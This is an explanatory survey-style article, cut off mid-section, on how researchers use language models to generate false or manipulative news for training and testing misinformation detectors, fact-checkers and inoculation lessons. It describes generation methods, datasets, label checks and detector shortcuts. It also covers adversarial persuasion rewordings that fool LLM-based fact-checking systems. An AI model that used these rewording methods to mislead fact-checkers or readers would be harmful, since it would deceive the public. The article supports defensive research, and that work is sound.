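# Using language models to write persuasive falsehoods for building and testing misinformation defences

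## What are misinformation defences, and why have a language model attack them?

Misinformation defences are methods for recognising false or misleading messages, checking their claims, or preparing people to resist them. Some are computer programs, and others are lessons or warnings. Since about 2019, researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, to produce fake news, propaganda and slanted rewordings of claims. They train defences on these texts or use them to find where defences fail. A *generated attack* is a false or manipulative text that a language model writes for either purpose.

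Definitions of misinformation vary. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), defines *misinformation* as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless of its source or intention". *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. The psychologists prefer the broader word because motive is hard to prove without legal or historical documents. The European Commission's *online disinformation* page limits misinformation to content that people share without harmful intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report adds malinformation, which is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, and avoids the phrase "fake news" as inadequate and politicised. The broad sense is the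 practical one for research on defences, because a program given only a text has no access to its author's motives.

*Propaganda* is deliberate, systematic messaging that aims to shape opinion or behaviour, and it may be true, false or selective. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) point out in *When Agents Persuade* that propagandists cherry-pick facts and use emotional and psychological tricks, which makes propaganda harder to detect than a plain falsehood. A fact-checker could find nothing to correct in such a text.

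Persuasiveness and truth are separate properties. "Only a fool would doubt what every seasoned cook knows: water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the beach" is pushy but true, while "At sea level, pure water boils at 90 degrees Celsius" is dull and false. Real cases are often less clear-cut. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, and there was no evidence for that at the time. The article became the most shared story on Facebook that quarter.

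In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change. They worked seven *persuasion techniques* (named rhetorical devices, such as loaded language) into both kinds. On average the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true statements. Most Europeans already accept those statements, so agreement had more room to fall than to rise. However, appeals to authority and false either-or choices did favour false claims over true ones. A researcher can therefore identify manipulative wording in a text without knowing whether it will persuade anybody.

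### Detectors, fact-checking systems and inoculation

A *detector* is a classifier, a program that gives a text a label such as "fake" or "propaganda". Developers train it on texts that people have labelled, adjusting its internal settings until its answers match the labels, and then test it on texts they held back. Jose and colleagues built one from 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. It reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that really are propaganda, and recall, the share of all propaganda that the detector flags.) About 72% of the propaganda articles came from one older dataset and 96% of the others came from another, so part of the score may reflect the detector learning to tell the datasets apart. However, human annotators agreed with 183 of its 200 labels on newly generated articles. In *A Survey on Automated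 Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) warn that systems which rely on surface patterns, without considering the state of the world, miss misinformation that is well presented.

*Automated fact-checking* compares claims with outside evidence. Guo and colleagues note that a professional may need hours or days to check one claim. Automated systems split the work into steps. They pick out a claim that evidence could settle (such as the boiling point of water, but not the beauty of cubist art), search an encyclopedia or the web for relevant passages, and compare the claim with them. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a competition on real-world claims in which systems chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. A correct verdict earned credit only if the evidence behind it also passed a quality threshold.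 The winning entry, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich, 2025), ran on a single graphics card within a limit of 60 seconds per claim and used *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The verdict is "supported" rather than "true" because many systems never assess whether their evidence is trustworthy, and so can establish only whether a claim agrees with the passages they retrieved.

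*Inoculation*, or prebunking, works on people instead of texts. A lesson, game or short video warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows a weakened example, and explains what is wrong with it. Bruns and colleagues observe that the lesson can target a technique instead of a particular false claim, so it can cover messages nobody has written yet. They also cite evidence that the protection tends to fade after about two weeks. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) caution that people who have had the lesson recognise manipulation better when a researcher asks them to look for it, but may not notice it unprompted while scrolling.

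### Catalogues of persuasion techniques

Both detectors and inoculation lessons need a list of things to look for. Lists of propaganda techniques go back at least to the 1930s and vary a good deal in length, from seven entries to 69. The one that shaped current research is the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a collection of 451 news articles from 48 outlets in which Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators mark every passage that used one of 18 techniques. For SemEval 2023, a yearly competition in language processing, organisers extended the list to 23 techniques in six groups and applied it to news in several languages. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, use a version with 25. The six groups have stayed the same:

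| Group | What the text does | An example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Turns from the topic to the people involved | Name-calling: gives a person or group a label that the audience fears, hates or admires |
| Justification | Backs a statement with an appeal | Appeal to popularity: argues that everyone else already agrees |
| Simplification | Makes a problem look simpler than it is | False dilemma: presents two options as the only ones |
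| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Whataboutism: answers a criticism by charging the critic with hypocrisy |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogan: a brief, striking phrase |
| Manipulative wording | Works on the emotions, or confuses, through choice of words | Loaded language: words with strong emotional overtones |

With a catalogue of techniques, researchers can ask a language model to use one at a time and see which ones a defence handles poorly. But the catalogue by Da San Martino and colleagues includes only techniques that an annotator can judge from the text alone. It leaves out card stacking, the selective presentation of facts, because spotting it requires comparing the article with outside sources. A detector that has learned the whole catalogue may therefore still miss a calm, one-sided article in which every sentence is accurate.

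### Why real examples run short

The internet supplies defenders with plenty of misinformation, but it comes without labels, and labelling is slow. Annotating the Propaganda Techniques Corpus took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article. Even among trained annotators, initial agreement on which passages to mark was only 0.30 in one team and 0.34 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was mostly because one annotator had overlooked a passage that the other had caught, and agreement rose considerably once they had discussed the cases with a third person. Da San Martino and colleagues could not use cheaper labour because, in a preliminary trial, the average annotator could not set aside personal views and was unlikely to mark a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if its ideas were congenial.

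The existing labels are unevenly spread across techniques. The finished corpus contains 2,547 instances of loaded language but only 17 of bandwagon appeals and 15 of straw man arguments, in which a writer refutes a distorted version of an opponent's position. A classifier can learn very little from 15 examples. The larger SemEval collection has the same problem. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) counted 26,663 paragraphs in six languages and still found no examples of some techniques in some languages.

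A common shortcut is to label articles by their outlet. Jose and colleagues describe a dataset of about 51,000 articles whose compilers labelled everything from a propagandistic website as propaganda and everything from a reliable one as clean. This is quick, but Da San Martino and colleagues object that propagandistic outlets also run neutral stories, which help their credibility, and that respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. They accept such labels for training a system but not for evaluating it.

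Real examples also go out of date. If a language model read the published fact-check of an old claim during training, its correct verdict may come from memory rather than checking. To reduce that risk, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) uses one set of claims from fact-checking articles published from November 2023 onward, after GPT-4o's training data ended. It keeps only claims with an explicit release date, which leaves 199. Testing a model with more recent training data would require newer claims.

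Examples of misinformation are scarcest at the start of a new campaign, when a defence would be most useful. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that detectors can be trained on old stories from accounts and websites that platforms have blocked, but that newly created accounts have left few samples. A defender therefore has almost unlimited genuine news to learn from but very little of the particular deception now in circulation.

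### From threat models to generated attacks

Zellers and colleagues, who built an early fake-article generator, Grover, borrowed *threat modelling* from computer security. Before security engineers build a defence, they set out who might attack it and what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the adversary wants stories that are viral or persuasive and that look real to readers and to the detector. The verifier wants to sort real stories from fake ones despite having few samples of the fakes.

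A threat model also determines how a result should be interpreted. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model reword claims with persuasion techniques, and described two attackers. The "blind" attacker applies a technique at random and knows nothing about the system. The "oracle" attacker can query the system's classifier and keeps whichever rewording misleads it most. Figures for the oracle attacker describe a worst case and would be a poor forecast of ordinary misuse. The main classifier was much smaller than the attacking model. Leite and colleagues added two language models of roughly the attacker's size, on the assumption that both sides use the same freely available models. Their results may not carry over to a defender with a much larger model.

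Researchers use generated attacks in three ways. As *training data*, the attacks fill gaps in the labelled examples. A detector trained on the same misleading content in several styles is less likely to rely on tone. Leite and colleagues use the attacks as *test material*, to measure how often a system that judged the original claim correctly misjudges the reworded one. The attacks also serve as *teaching material*, by supplying the weakened examples that inoculation requires. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reports that generative AI can help produce prebunking and rebuttal content at scale, though one system it describes, which writes counter-messages to COVID-19 misinformation, has not yet been tested for its effect on what users do.

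*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a July 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, offers a way to relate these uses. It gives language models three possible roles: attacker, defender and victim. A victim is a checking system, built around a language model, that an adversary can mislead. In training, an attacker model supplies examples to a defender. In testing, it confronts a potential victim, which may well be another language model. Teaching fits the scheme less well, because human readers must withstand the attack and the survey's victims are all machines. Wei and colleagues find that work on victims is growing but still comparatively limited, and that there are still few datasets of machine-generated misinformation. They found no defence aimed directly at misinformation that a model has personalised or given an emotional slant.

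All of this work has a *dual use*, meaning that it can serve harm as well as protection. Rewordings that reveal a weakness to the operator of a fact-checking system also reveal it to propagandists, and a generator that produces training examples can just as readily produce falsehoods for publication. Openness lets other researchers check and build on a result, but it also makes misuse easier. Leite and colleagues released their code so that others could strengthen fact-checking systems, but nothing in the code restricts it to that purpose. Keeping a generator secret can also weaken defences. Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing Grover to the public because the best detector of Grover's articles, among those they tried, was a version of Grover itself.

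## How do researchers generate false or manipulative text, and how do they check it?

Generated text is of little use unless the researcher knows whether it is true, so researchers seldom ask a language model simply to make something up. They usually start from material that a journalist or fact-checker has already verified or debunked, and have the model change only one aspect of it. Altering a fact in a true article should make it false, and rewording a false claim should leave it false. Researchers can therefore skip most of the slow labelling that human-written examples require, but the labels are right only if the model did what the researcher intended.

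### Five families of generation

Suppose that a town museum opened in 1974 and added a new wing in 1984, and that a local newspaper reported both facts correctly.

The loosest method is to give a model a headline, sometimes with metadata such as a date, author and outlet, and have it write the whole body of a news article. Grover, an early generator by Zellers and colleagues, does this. Given a headline about the museum's anniversary, a model would have to invent the director's name and the quotations. Such articles suit detectors, which judge a text as a whole, better than they suit fact-checking systems, because nobody has a list of which details are false.

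A second method alters facts in a real article. For example, a researcher might change an opening date to 1984 but keep the story, structure and tone. Because the researcher has both versions, they know where the error is, which makes the method useful for testing fact-checking systems. It is also a hard test for detectors, since the true and false versions have nearly the same style.

Rewording a known falsehood instead keeps the content and changes the vocabulary, tone or length. "The museum opened in 1984" might become "The museum first welcomed visitors in 1984". If a system rejects the first sentence and accepts the second, the wording must have caused the mistake. Rewording is therefore a good way to test the robustness of either kind of system.

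Adding a persuasion technique is a narrower kind of rewording, as in "As everybody in town knows, the museum opened in 1984." The claim should remain exactly as false as before. Leite and colleagues test fact-checking systems with such texts, and an inoculation lesson can use them to show a learner one technique at a time. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) includes a related step, where a model adds invented quotations or citations from authorities. Each invented quotation is a new falsehood, so this step also changes the article's factual content. Articles with invented authorities were easier to detect than articles with a more journalistic style or extra true statements, probably because a detector can recognise a made-up source as an error.

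The last family of methods starts from a theory of why deception works. *MegaFake* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) draws on four theories from psychology and the study of narrative. According to cognitive dissonance theory, for example, people dislike holding contradictory beliefs, so a reader who recognises part of an article as true may accept the rest to avoid the discomfort. The texts based on this theory blend a true article with a false one on a similar subject. The approach fixes the psychological mechanism and varies the source material and the type of edit. It suits large, varied training sets for detectors. However, the four types of text are produced by restyling an article, altering its facts, blending two articles, and writing from a headline, so the theory mostly organises existing methods.

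An article's true or false label becomes less certain as the model contributes more. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of news recommendation, ranks three methods by the model's involvement, from paraphrasing an article, to making it more convincing, to composing a new one from its title and main content. The study used all three to produce false news but only paraphrasing to produce true news, because the other two could change whether the article was true.

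### The main datasets

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, wanted to compare human-written and generated misinformation with the same meaning, so that any difference in how hard it was to detect would come from style. They took 587 false items about politics, celebrities and COVID-19. Seven models each paraphrased the items, rewrote them to be more convincing, and expanded their opening sentences into full stories. Ten crowd workers then judged samples of ChatGPT's versions of the political stories. They recognised 40.7% of the human-written falsehoods, 38.4% of the paraphrases, 24.2% of the rewritten versions and 21.4% of the expansions. GPT-4's detection rate on the political stories followed the same pattern, falling from 48.6% for the originals to 22.0% for the expansions.

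How much this shows about style depends on how well the meaning stayed fixed. Meaning was most secure in the paraphrases, which were barely harder for people to detect than the originals. The expansions were much harder, but a model that turns a few sentences into a story must add material. To support their claim that the meaning stayed the same, Chen and Shu gave examples and a map of embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) on which most of the generated and human-written texts overlapped. This map is better evidence that texts share a topic than that they share a truth value, since two sentences giving different opening dates for the museum could sit very close together. The generated collection also contains no true items, so a detector that labelled everything false would get a perfect score.

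In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite true news articles and social media posts, altering the facts to produce false versions and paraphrasing to produce true ones. Both kinds of rewriting came in three strengths, from minor to critical. Since a machine wrote both the true and the false texts, a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising machine writing. The language models they tried as detectors generally had the most trouble with minor changes.

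Satapara, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Fighting Fire with Fire*, produced accurate and faulty summaries of Indian news articles in English. Each faulty summary contains one of four errors: an invented event, a statement or action attributed to the wrong person, a wrong quantity, or a slanted account that keeps the basic story. The best classifier reached an average F1 of 0.57 across the five classes when given only the summary, and 0.63 when also given a matching news article. It correctly identified only 15% of the summaries with wrong quantities without the article and 18% with it. A wrong number barely changes the style of a text, and this classifier was also poor at comparing numbers with a source.

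*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) describes VLPrompt, a method for altering real health news. Earlier methods tended either to lose supporting detail or to change one fact and leave the rest of the article contradicting it. VLPrompt changes several connected elements so that the article consistently supports a different conclusion in its original style. Two readers judged ten articles from each method and recognised about one in eight of the VLPrompt articles as fake, but twenty judgements per method are too few to rank the methods precisely.

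MegaFake is far larger than these collections, but all of it derives from one collection of celebrity news. ManyFake, the April 2026 dataset by Wang, Koneru and colleagues, is about a ninth of MegaFake's size, but it uses newer models and covers eight topics. It also reproduces the strategies that participants favoured in an earlier university competition, including repeated rounds of revision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran that competition for *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, and its 110 participants used language models to write 252 fake stories.

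| Dataset | Starting material | Generating models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMFake (Chen and Shu) | False stories about politics, celebrities and COVID-19 | ChatGPT, three Llama 2 models, three Vicuna models | 587 items, each in three versions by each of seven models, plus smaller sets |
| F3 (Lucas and colleagues) | True news and posts about politics and COVID-19 | GPT-3.5 | 16,915 false and 10,752 true |
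| FakeSumm (Satapara and colleagues) | Indian news | GPT-4 for faulty summaries, GPT-3.5 for accurate ones | 989 faulty and 5,964 accurate |
| VLPFN (Sun and colleagues) | Health news | Several, including GPT-4 and Vicuna | 1,345 generated fakes, 469 human-written fakes, 1,360 real articles |
| MegaFake (Wang, Ma and colleagues) | Celebrity news | ChatGLM3 and GLM-4 | 46,096 labelled fake and 17,871 labelled legitimate |
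| ManyFake (Wang, Koneru and colleagues) | Claims checked by the website Snopes | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Qwen3 for revisions | 6,798, all labelled fake |

ManyFake also shows that the earlier, very low scores of older models understate what a detector can now do. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flagged about 29% of the articles that expanded a false statement and under 2% of those that slightly misrepresented a true one. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode at a medium setting, flagged about 95% of the first kind and between 61% and 66% of the second. Small distortions are still harder to catch. Part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to label any article fake, which can't be tested on ManyFake because it contains no true articles.

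Wei and colleagues observe that most misinformation datasets test only one or two of three kinds of signal: the text itself, how people share it, and outside evidence.

### Checking the labels

*Label preservation* is the requirement that a reworded claim remain as true or as false as the original. Suppose a researcher asks a model to reword the false claim that the museum opened in 1984. Several things can happen:

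| Output | Problem | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum first welcomed visitors in 1984." | None: the claim is still false | Keep |
| "The museum took its present form in 1984." | Arguably true, because of the new wing | Discard |
| "The museum opened in the twentieth century." | True, because the rewording is too vague | Discard |
| "The museum opened in 1974, not 1984." | The model corrected the falsehood | Discard |
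| The model declines to answer | There is no claim to test | Discard |

Researchers need programs to do most of this sorting when a dataset is large. Lucas and colleagues began with 43,272 generated texts. Three language models voted on whether each text followed logically from its source, as a paraphrase should and an altered version should not. This removed 3,617 texts. A second program then scored each remaining text from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with the source. The researchers kept "false" texts that scored at most 0.36 and "true" texts that scored at least 0.61, which removed 3,281 supposedly false texts and 8,707 supposedly true ones. In total they discarded about 36% of what GPT-3.5 had produced. Most of the texts removed in the second step were paraphrases that no longer agreed closely enough with the source, so researchers need to check the supposedly true texts as well as the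 false ones.

Sun and colleagues had a language model compare each altered health article with its original and reject the altered version if only the wording differed. About 65% of the articles made with VLPrompt passed. Only 8% passed when the method was to change the answer to a question about one detail, partly because the generating model tended to undo small changes while making the article consistent. Two people reviewed 160 decisions and agreed with all 80 acceptances and 57 of the 80 rejections. The other 23 rejected articles did differ from their originals, but only in minor ways.

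Filters like these can therefore make a dataset easier than the real detection problem. Changing one date in a long article may hardly lower its agreement score, so the filter may discard the article as not false enough. But the ManyFake results suggest that these small distortions are the ones detectors miss.

Human review can catch errors that an automatic score misses. For ManyFake, two trained researchers each checked 480 first drafts, 80 from each of six strategies, and could consult outside fact-checking sources. They flagged 49. In seven the model had refused to write something false, in seven it had mentioned that the story was fictional, and in 17 it had corrected the false statement. The other 18 contained news that the reviewers could not confirm as true or false. Wang, Koneru and colleagues then used keywords and a language model to search the whole dataset for the first three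 problems, and removed what they found. After that, 96% of the articles in the reviewed sample were acceptable, and the rest were the unverifiable ones, which had not been removed.

The two reviewers agreed on 93.5% of items, but nearly everything passed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each approved nine items in ten at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Disagreement can also be a good reason to drop a sentence. For example, reviewers who had the museum's records would probably agree about a sentence that says "first welcomed visitors" but might well disagree about one that says "took its present form".

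The last check is for *leakage*, which occurs when information about the test examples reaches a system during training. If one false version of the museum story is in the training set and another is in the test set, a detector can learn that "museum" and "1984" together mean "fake", and score well without having learned anything about misinformation. Researchers can prevent this by putting every version of a story in the same set. Keeping the same mix of true and false texts in both sets, as Lucas and colleagues did, is a separate precaution that does not guarantee that all versions of a story stay together.

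Leakage can also occur if a language model's training data included the original story or its fact-check. Lucas and colleagues therefore kept a separate test set based on news from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. The detectors they had trained from general-purpose language models had an average F1 of 0.93 on the older material and 0.80 on the newer, measured on generated and human-written texts together. A change of topics could account for some of the drop. *LiveFact*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues, uses a continuously updated benchmark rather than relying on a fixed cut-off date. The evidence available in the benchmark changes over time, as it does during a real news event.

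### What goes wrong in generated data

The most basic error is labelling a true text as false. In MegaFake, one of the four types of "fake" news consists of articles that a model has restyled without changing their content or meaning. When the source is a false story, the result is still false, but most of the sources are legitimate articles, which the model rewrote in an emotional or sensational tone. The published counts imply about 11,945 of these, or roughly a quarter of all the articles labelled fake. They could help train a detector of manipulative style, but they would teach a detector of falsehood that emotional writing is untrue, which is the mistake that training on several styles is supposed to prevent. Another 15,729 "fake" articles were generated from headlines alone, and about three-quarters of those headlines came from legitimate stories. The bodies probably contain many invented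 details, but the label is based only on how the articles were made.

Uniform style is harder to spot by reading individual examples. In FakeSumm, GPT-3.5 wrote the accurate summaries and GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones. Satapara and colleagues divided the work this way because the two models were equally good at accurate summaries, while GPT-4 was much better at faulty ones but cost about 15 times as much. They also took care to exclude phrases announcing that a summary was incorrect. Even so, a classifier could score well by telling the two models' writing apart. The recommendation study has a milder version of the problem, because its true articles are all paraphrases and its false ones are not.

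Even a single model's false texts can share patterns. Reviewers of the VLPrompt data noticed that models often reversed an article's opinion instead of changing its details, for example by presenting a healthy practice as risky. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) builds a detector around such patterns, using the traces that a generator's instructions leave in its wording. This may help against an adversary who uses similar instructions, but there is less reason to expect it to work against a human writer or a model with different instructions. Using the same model for true and false texts, as Lucas and colleagues did, removes one shortcut that a detector could rely on, and using several models for both would weaken another.

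Finally, a generated text can be false and correctly labelled but still unlike anything a propagandist would want to publish. Satapara and colleagues deliberately included some easy errors, such as a report that the naturalist David Attenborough had scored a century at cricket, because these resemble the accidental mistakes of language models. For the harder category, they required the false summary to use only people and events from the original article. The museum's altered date is plausible enough, but publishing it would serve no obvious purpose.

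Sun and colleagues tried to measure this by asking their two readers whether each change seemed malicious or random. On a scale from 0 to 1, VLPrompt's articles averaged 0.78 and those with one altered detail averaged 0.56. ManyFake comes closer to realistic behaviour by copying what students did in a competition to write a convincing fake story, but students may not behave like an organised campaign. Wang, Koneru and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some campaigns have aimed mainly to damage trust in information generally. Stories written for that purpose might not need to be convincing.

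## Does training on generated falsehoods make detectors better?

Training a detector on generated falsehoods is worthwhile only if it helps the detector recognise the misinformation that people actually publish. People write much of that misinformation without a language model, or with a different model from the researcher's. Several studies have found gains, but the training can have a serious side effect. A detector that sees machine-written text only in false articles can learn to treat machine writing itself as a sign of falsehood.

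### Grover detected machine writing, not falsehood

An ordinary language model treats a document as one stream of text and predicts each word from the words before it. News articles have more structure than that, so Grover, the 2019 generator, models an article as a joint probability distribution over five fields:

p(source, date, authors, headline, body)

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of the fields, so it also determines how likely any one field is, given the others. To approximate it, Zellers and colleagues randomly divided the fields of each training article into two groups and trained the model to predict one group and then the other. Grover could therefore write a body to fit a headline, invent an author for the finished article, and then replace the headline with one that suited the article better.

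Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 articles generated by Grover and 5,000 written by humans, then tested them on 8,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time. A version of Grover adapted for classification was right 92% of the time, and the best of the other detectors was right 73% of the time. But the Grover detector started from an earlier snapshot of the model that generated the articles, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown generator would not have.

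The labels in this test were "human" and "machine". The human-written articles were all ordinary news, so the test contained no human-written misinformation. Grover wrote the other articles from the same kind of headlines and metadata. The detectors succeeded by finding traces of how the text was made. When a model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, the text drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. Restricting the choice to more likely words reduces the drift but leaves other traces. Neither kind of trace depends on whether the article is true, so a perfect detector of this sort would flag an accurate article by Grover and pass a false one by a person.

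Zellers and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the trustworthiness of 100 articles of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3. Articles from known propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Grover's versions of mainstream news scored lower than the originals. The question was "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?", which is mostly about style, so the ratings show that Grover made propaganda sound more like journalism, but not that anybody believed it. Grover's versions also matched their headlines slightly less well than the originals did, so they may have lost some of the original message.

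### Imitating human-written disinformation

Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, tried to generate articles that would help detectors catch human-written disinformation. They first analysed about 40 false articles from untrustworthy websites. About a third used propaganda techniques, and more than half mixed false claims with true ones, often containing only one or two false claims. Articles by earlier generators were almost entirely false and did not use propaganda techniques deliberately.

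Huang and McKeown's method starts with a genuine news article and replaces its most important sentence with a plausible false one. A second program checks whether the new sentence follows from the old one, because if it does, it would still be true. Training rewards the generator for avoiding such sentences, which reduced their share from 7.8% to 3.2%. The method then adds either loaded language or an invented quotation from an authority to some of the articles. Crowd workers checked the new sentences against trustworthy news media, and Huang and McKeown kept only those the workers judged inaccurate. The resulting dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them real. Of the fake ones, 30% contain an appeal to authority, 30% contain loaded language, and 40% have only the false sentence.

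They trained two detectors, Grover and RoBERTa, on PropaNews and tested them on articles that the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes had assessed. RoBERTa is a 2019 language model that developers often adapt for classification. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake article as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is chance.

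| Training data | RoBERTa on PolitiFact | Grover on PolitiFact | RoBERTa on Snopes | Grover on Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier generator | 57.7 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| New method, no human checking | 60.4 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| PropaNews | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| PropaNews without either technique | 61.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

Detectors trained on PropaNews scored 3.6 to 7.7 points higher than those trained on the output of the best earlier generator. (The paper's abstract calls these F1 scores, but they match the AUC results.) Removing both propaganda techniques lowered scores by 3 to 8 points in three of the four comparisons and by almost nothing in the fourth, so the techniques seem to help. Human checking helped too. However, scores varied by several points between training runs, and the detectors were still not good, with even the best results on Snopes barely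 above chance.

Adding generated data stopped improving performance once the unchecked dataset was about five times its original size, and the detector still performed clearly worse than one trained on human-written examples. Huang and McKeown attributed about 30% of RoBERTa's errors to a lack of reference knowledge, such as what a law requires, and another 48% to a lack of recent news, which restyled old news could not supply. The detector recognised 69% of the fake articles published before 2019 but only 52% of those published afterwards.

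### The authorship shortcut

A journalist wrote most of the text in a fake PropaNews article, so authorship is a weaker clue to whether the article is fake than it was in the Grover test. Many other datasets pair true articles written by humans with false ones written entirely by a machine. A detector trained on them may learn a *shortcut*, relying on a feature that matches the labels in its training data but does not make an article true or false. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) raises the same problem about studies of human readers. If participants can answer only "real" or "fake", neither answer properly fits a machine's paraphrase of a true story.

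Honest machine-written news is also common enough to matter. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that machine-written articles increased by 79% on mainstream websites and by 342% on misinformation websites between January 2022 and April 2023. Machine authorship may therefore have been weak evidence of unreliability at the time, but it would be a poor reason to call any particular article false.

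Su and colleagues trained detectors on human-written true and false articles, mostly celebrity news, and on false articles by ChatGPT. The large version of RoBERTa identified 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles, compared with 78% of the human-written false ones. But when ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the same detector classified only 24% of them as true. Nine other detectors correctly classified between 31% and 58%.

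Su and colleagues measured features such as punctuation, word length and emotional language to find out what the detectors might be relying on. ChatGPT's false articles differed from true human-written news more than human-written false articles did, which made them easy to pick out. When a simple classifier used only the features on which the two kinds of false article were similar, it became less biased. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on human-written falsehoods but fell from 77% to 72% on human-written true news, evidently because some of the removed features were useful.

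Adding paraphrased true news to the training data worked much better. RoBERTa's accuracy on paraphrased true news rose from 24% to 91%, and its accuracy on human-written falsehoods rose from 78% to 84%. This comparison did not include human-written true news, where a second study found a drawback.

### What happens when the mixture changes

For *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), the researchers varied the proportions of human and machine writing in the training data. These are the results for the large version of RoBERTa on celebrity news, as the percentage of each kind of article that it classified correctly:

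| Training data | Human-written, true | Machine-paraphrased, true | Human-written, false | Machine-written, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written articles only | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Human-written truths, with a third of the falsehoods machine-written | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| Human-written truths and machine-written falsehoods only | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| All four kinds equally | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

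The third row is the most worrying. This detector missed nearly nine in ten human-written falsehoods, yet a developer who tested it only on the kinds of article it had trained on would see scores of 97.6% and 99.8% and might conclude that the problem was solved. It had learned too little about truth to be useful, but it had learned something about truth as well as authorship, since a detector that only recognised machine writing would have labelled nearly every paraphrase false.

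The detector trained only on human-written articles gave the most even results, and it recognised 85% of the machine-written falsehoods without having seen any in training. ChatGPT had based these on the titles and descriptions of human-written false stories, so the similar subject matter may have helped. Even so, the result weakens the case for adding generated falsehoods. The detector trained on all four kinds of article had a higher average but wrongly flagged a third of the true articles written by people.

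Suppose a platform runs three of these detectors on 1,000 new articles. People wrote 500 of the true articles unaided, and honest journalists had a language model reword another 350. The remaining 150 articles are false: 100 human-written and 50 machine-written. If the accuracies in the table held, the detectors would flag these numbers as false:

| Kind of article | Number | Trained on human truths and machine falsehoods | Trained on human writing only | Trained on all four kinds |
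|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 500 | 12 | 81 | 167 |
| True, AI-assisted | 350 | 281 | 70 | 46 |
| False, human-written | 100 | 12 | 78 | 84 |
| False, machine-written | 50 | 50 | 43 | 50 |
| All flagged articles | | 355 | 272 | 347 |
| Share of flagged articles that are false | | 17% | 44% | 39% |

The detector trained on human truths and machine falsehoods would flag 293 true articles and 62 of the 150 false ones. It would classify 62% of the articles correctly, whereas labelling every article true would get 85% right. The detector trained only on human writing would catch 121 of the false articles, but it would still flag more true articles than false ones because there are so many more true articles. The mixture of articles is invented, and light editing would probably leave fewer traces than a complete paraphrase, so a real platform's numbers would differ. But a detector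 that is nearly perfect in a laboratory test could still do more harm than good.

Su and colleagues recommend training on human-written articles alone when the topics will stay the same. For new topics, they recommend adding some machine-written articles, both true and false, because this reduced the drop in accuracy when detectors moved from celebrity news to politics. The smaller drop is partly misleading, because on human-written true articles the detector trained on the mixture started from a lower accuracy and also ended lower. RoBERTa's accuracy on those articles in the political set was 31% after training on human writing alone and 22% after training on the mixture. The mixture did better on the other three kinds of article. The test is rough, because there were fewer than 200 political articles of each kind and the true human-written ones were about ten times as long as the false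 ones.

### Teaching a detector to ignore style

A different approach is to generate new wordings of known stories instead of new falsehoods, so that the fact-checkers' labels carry over.

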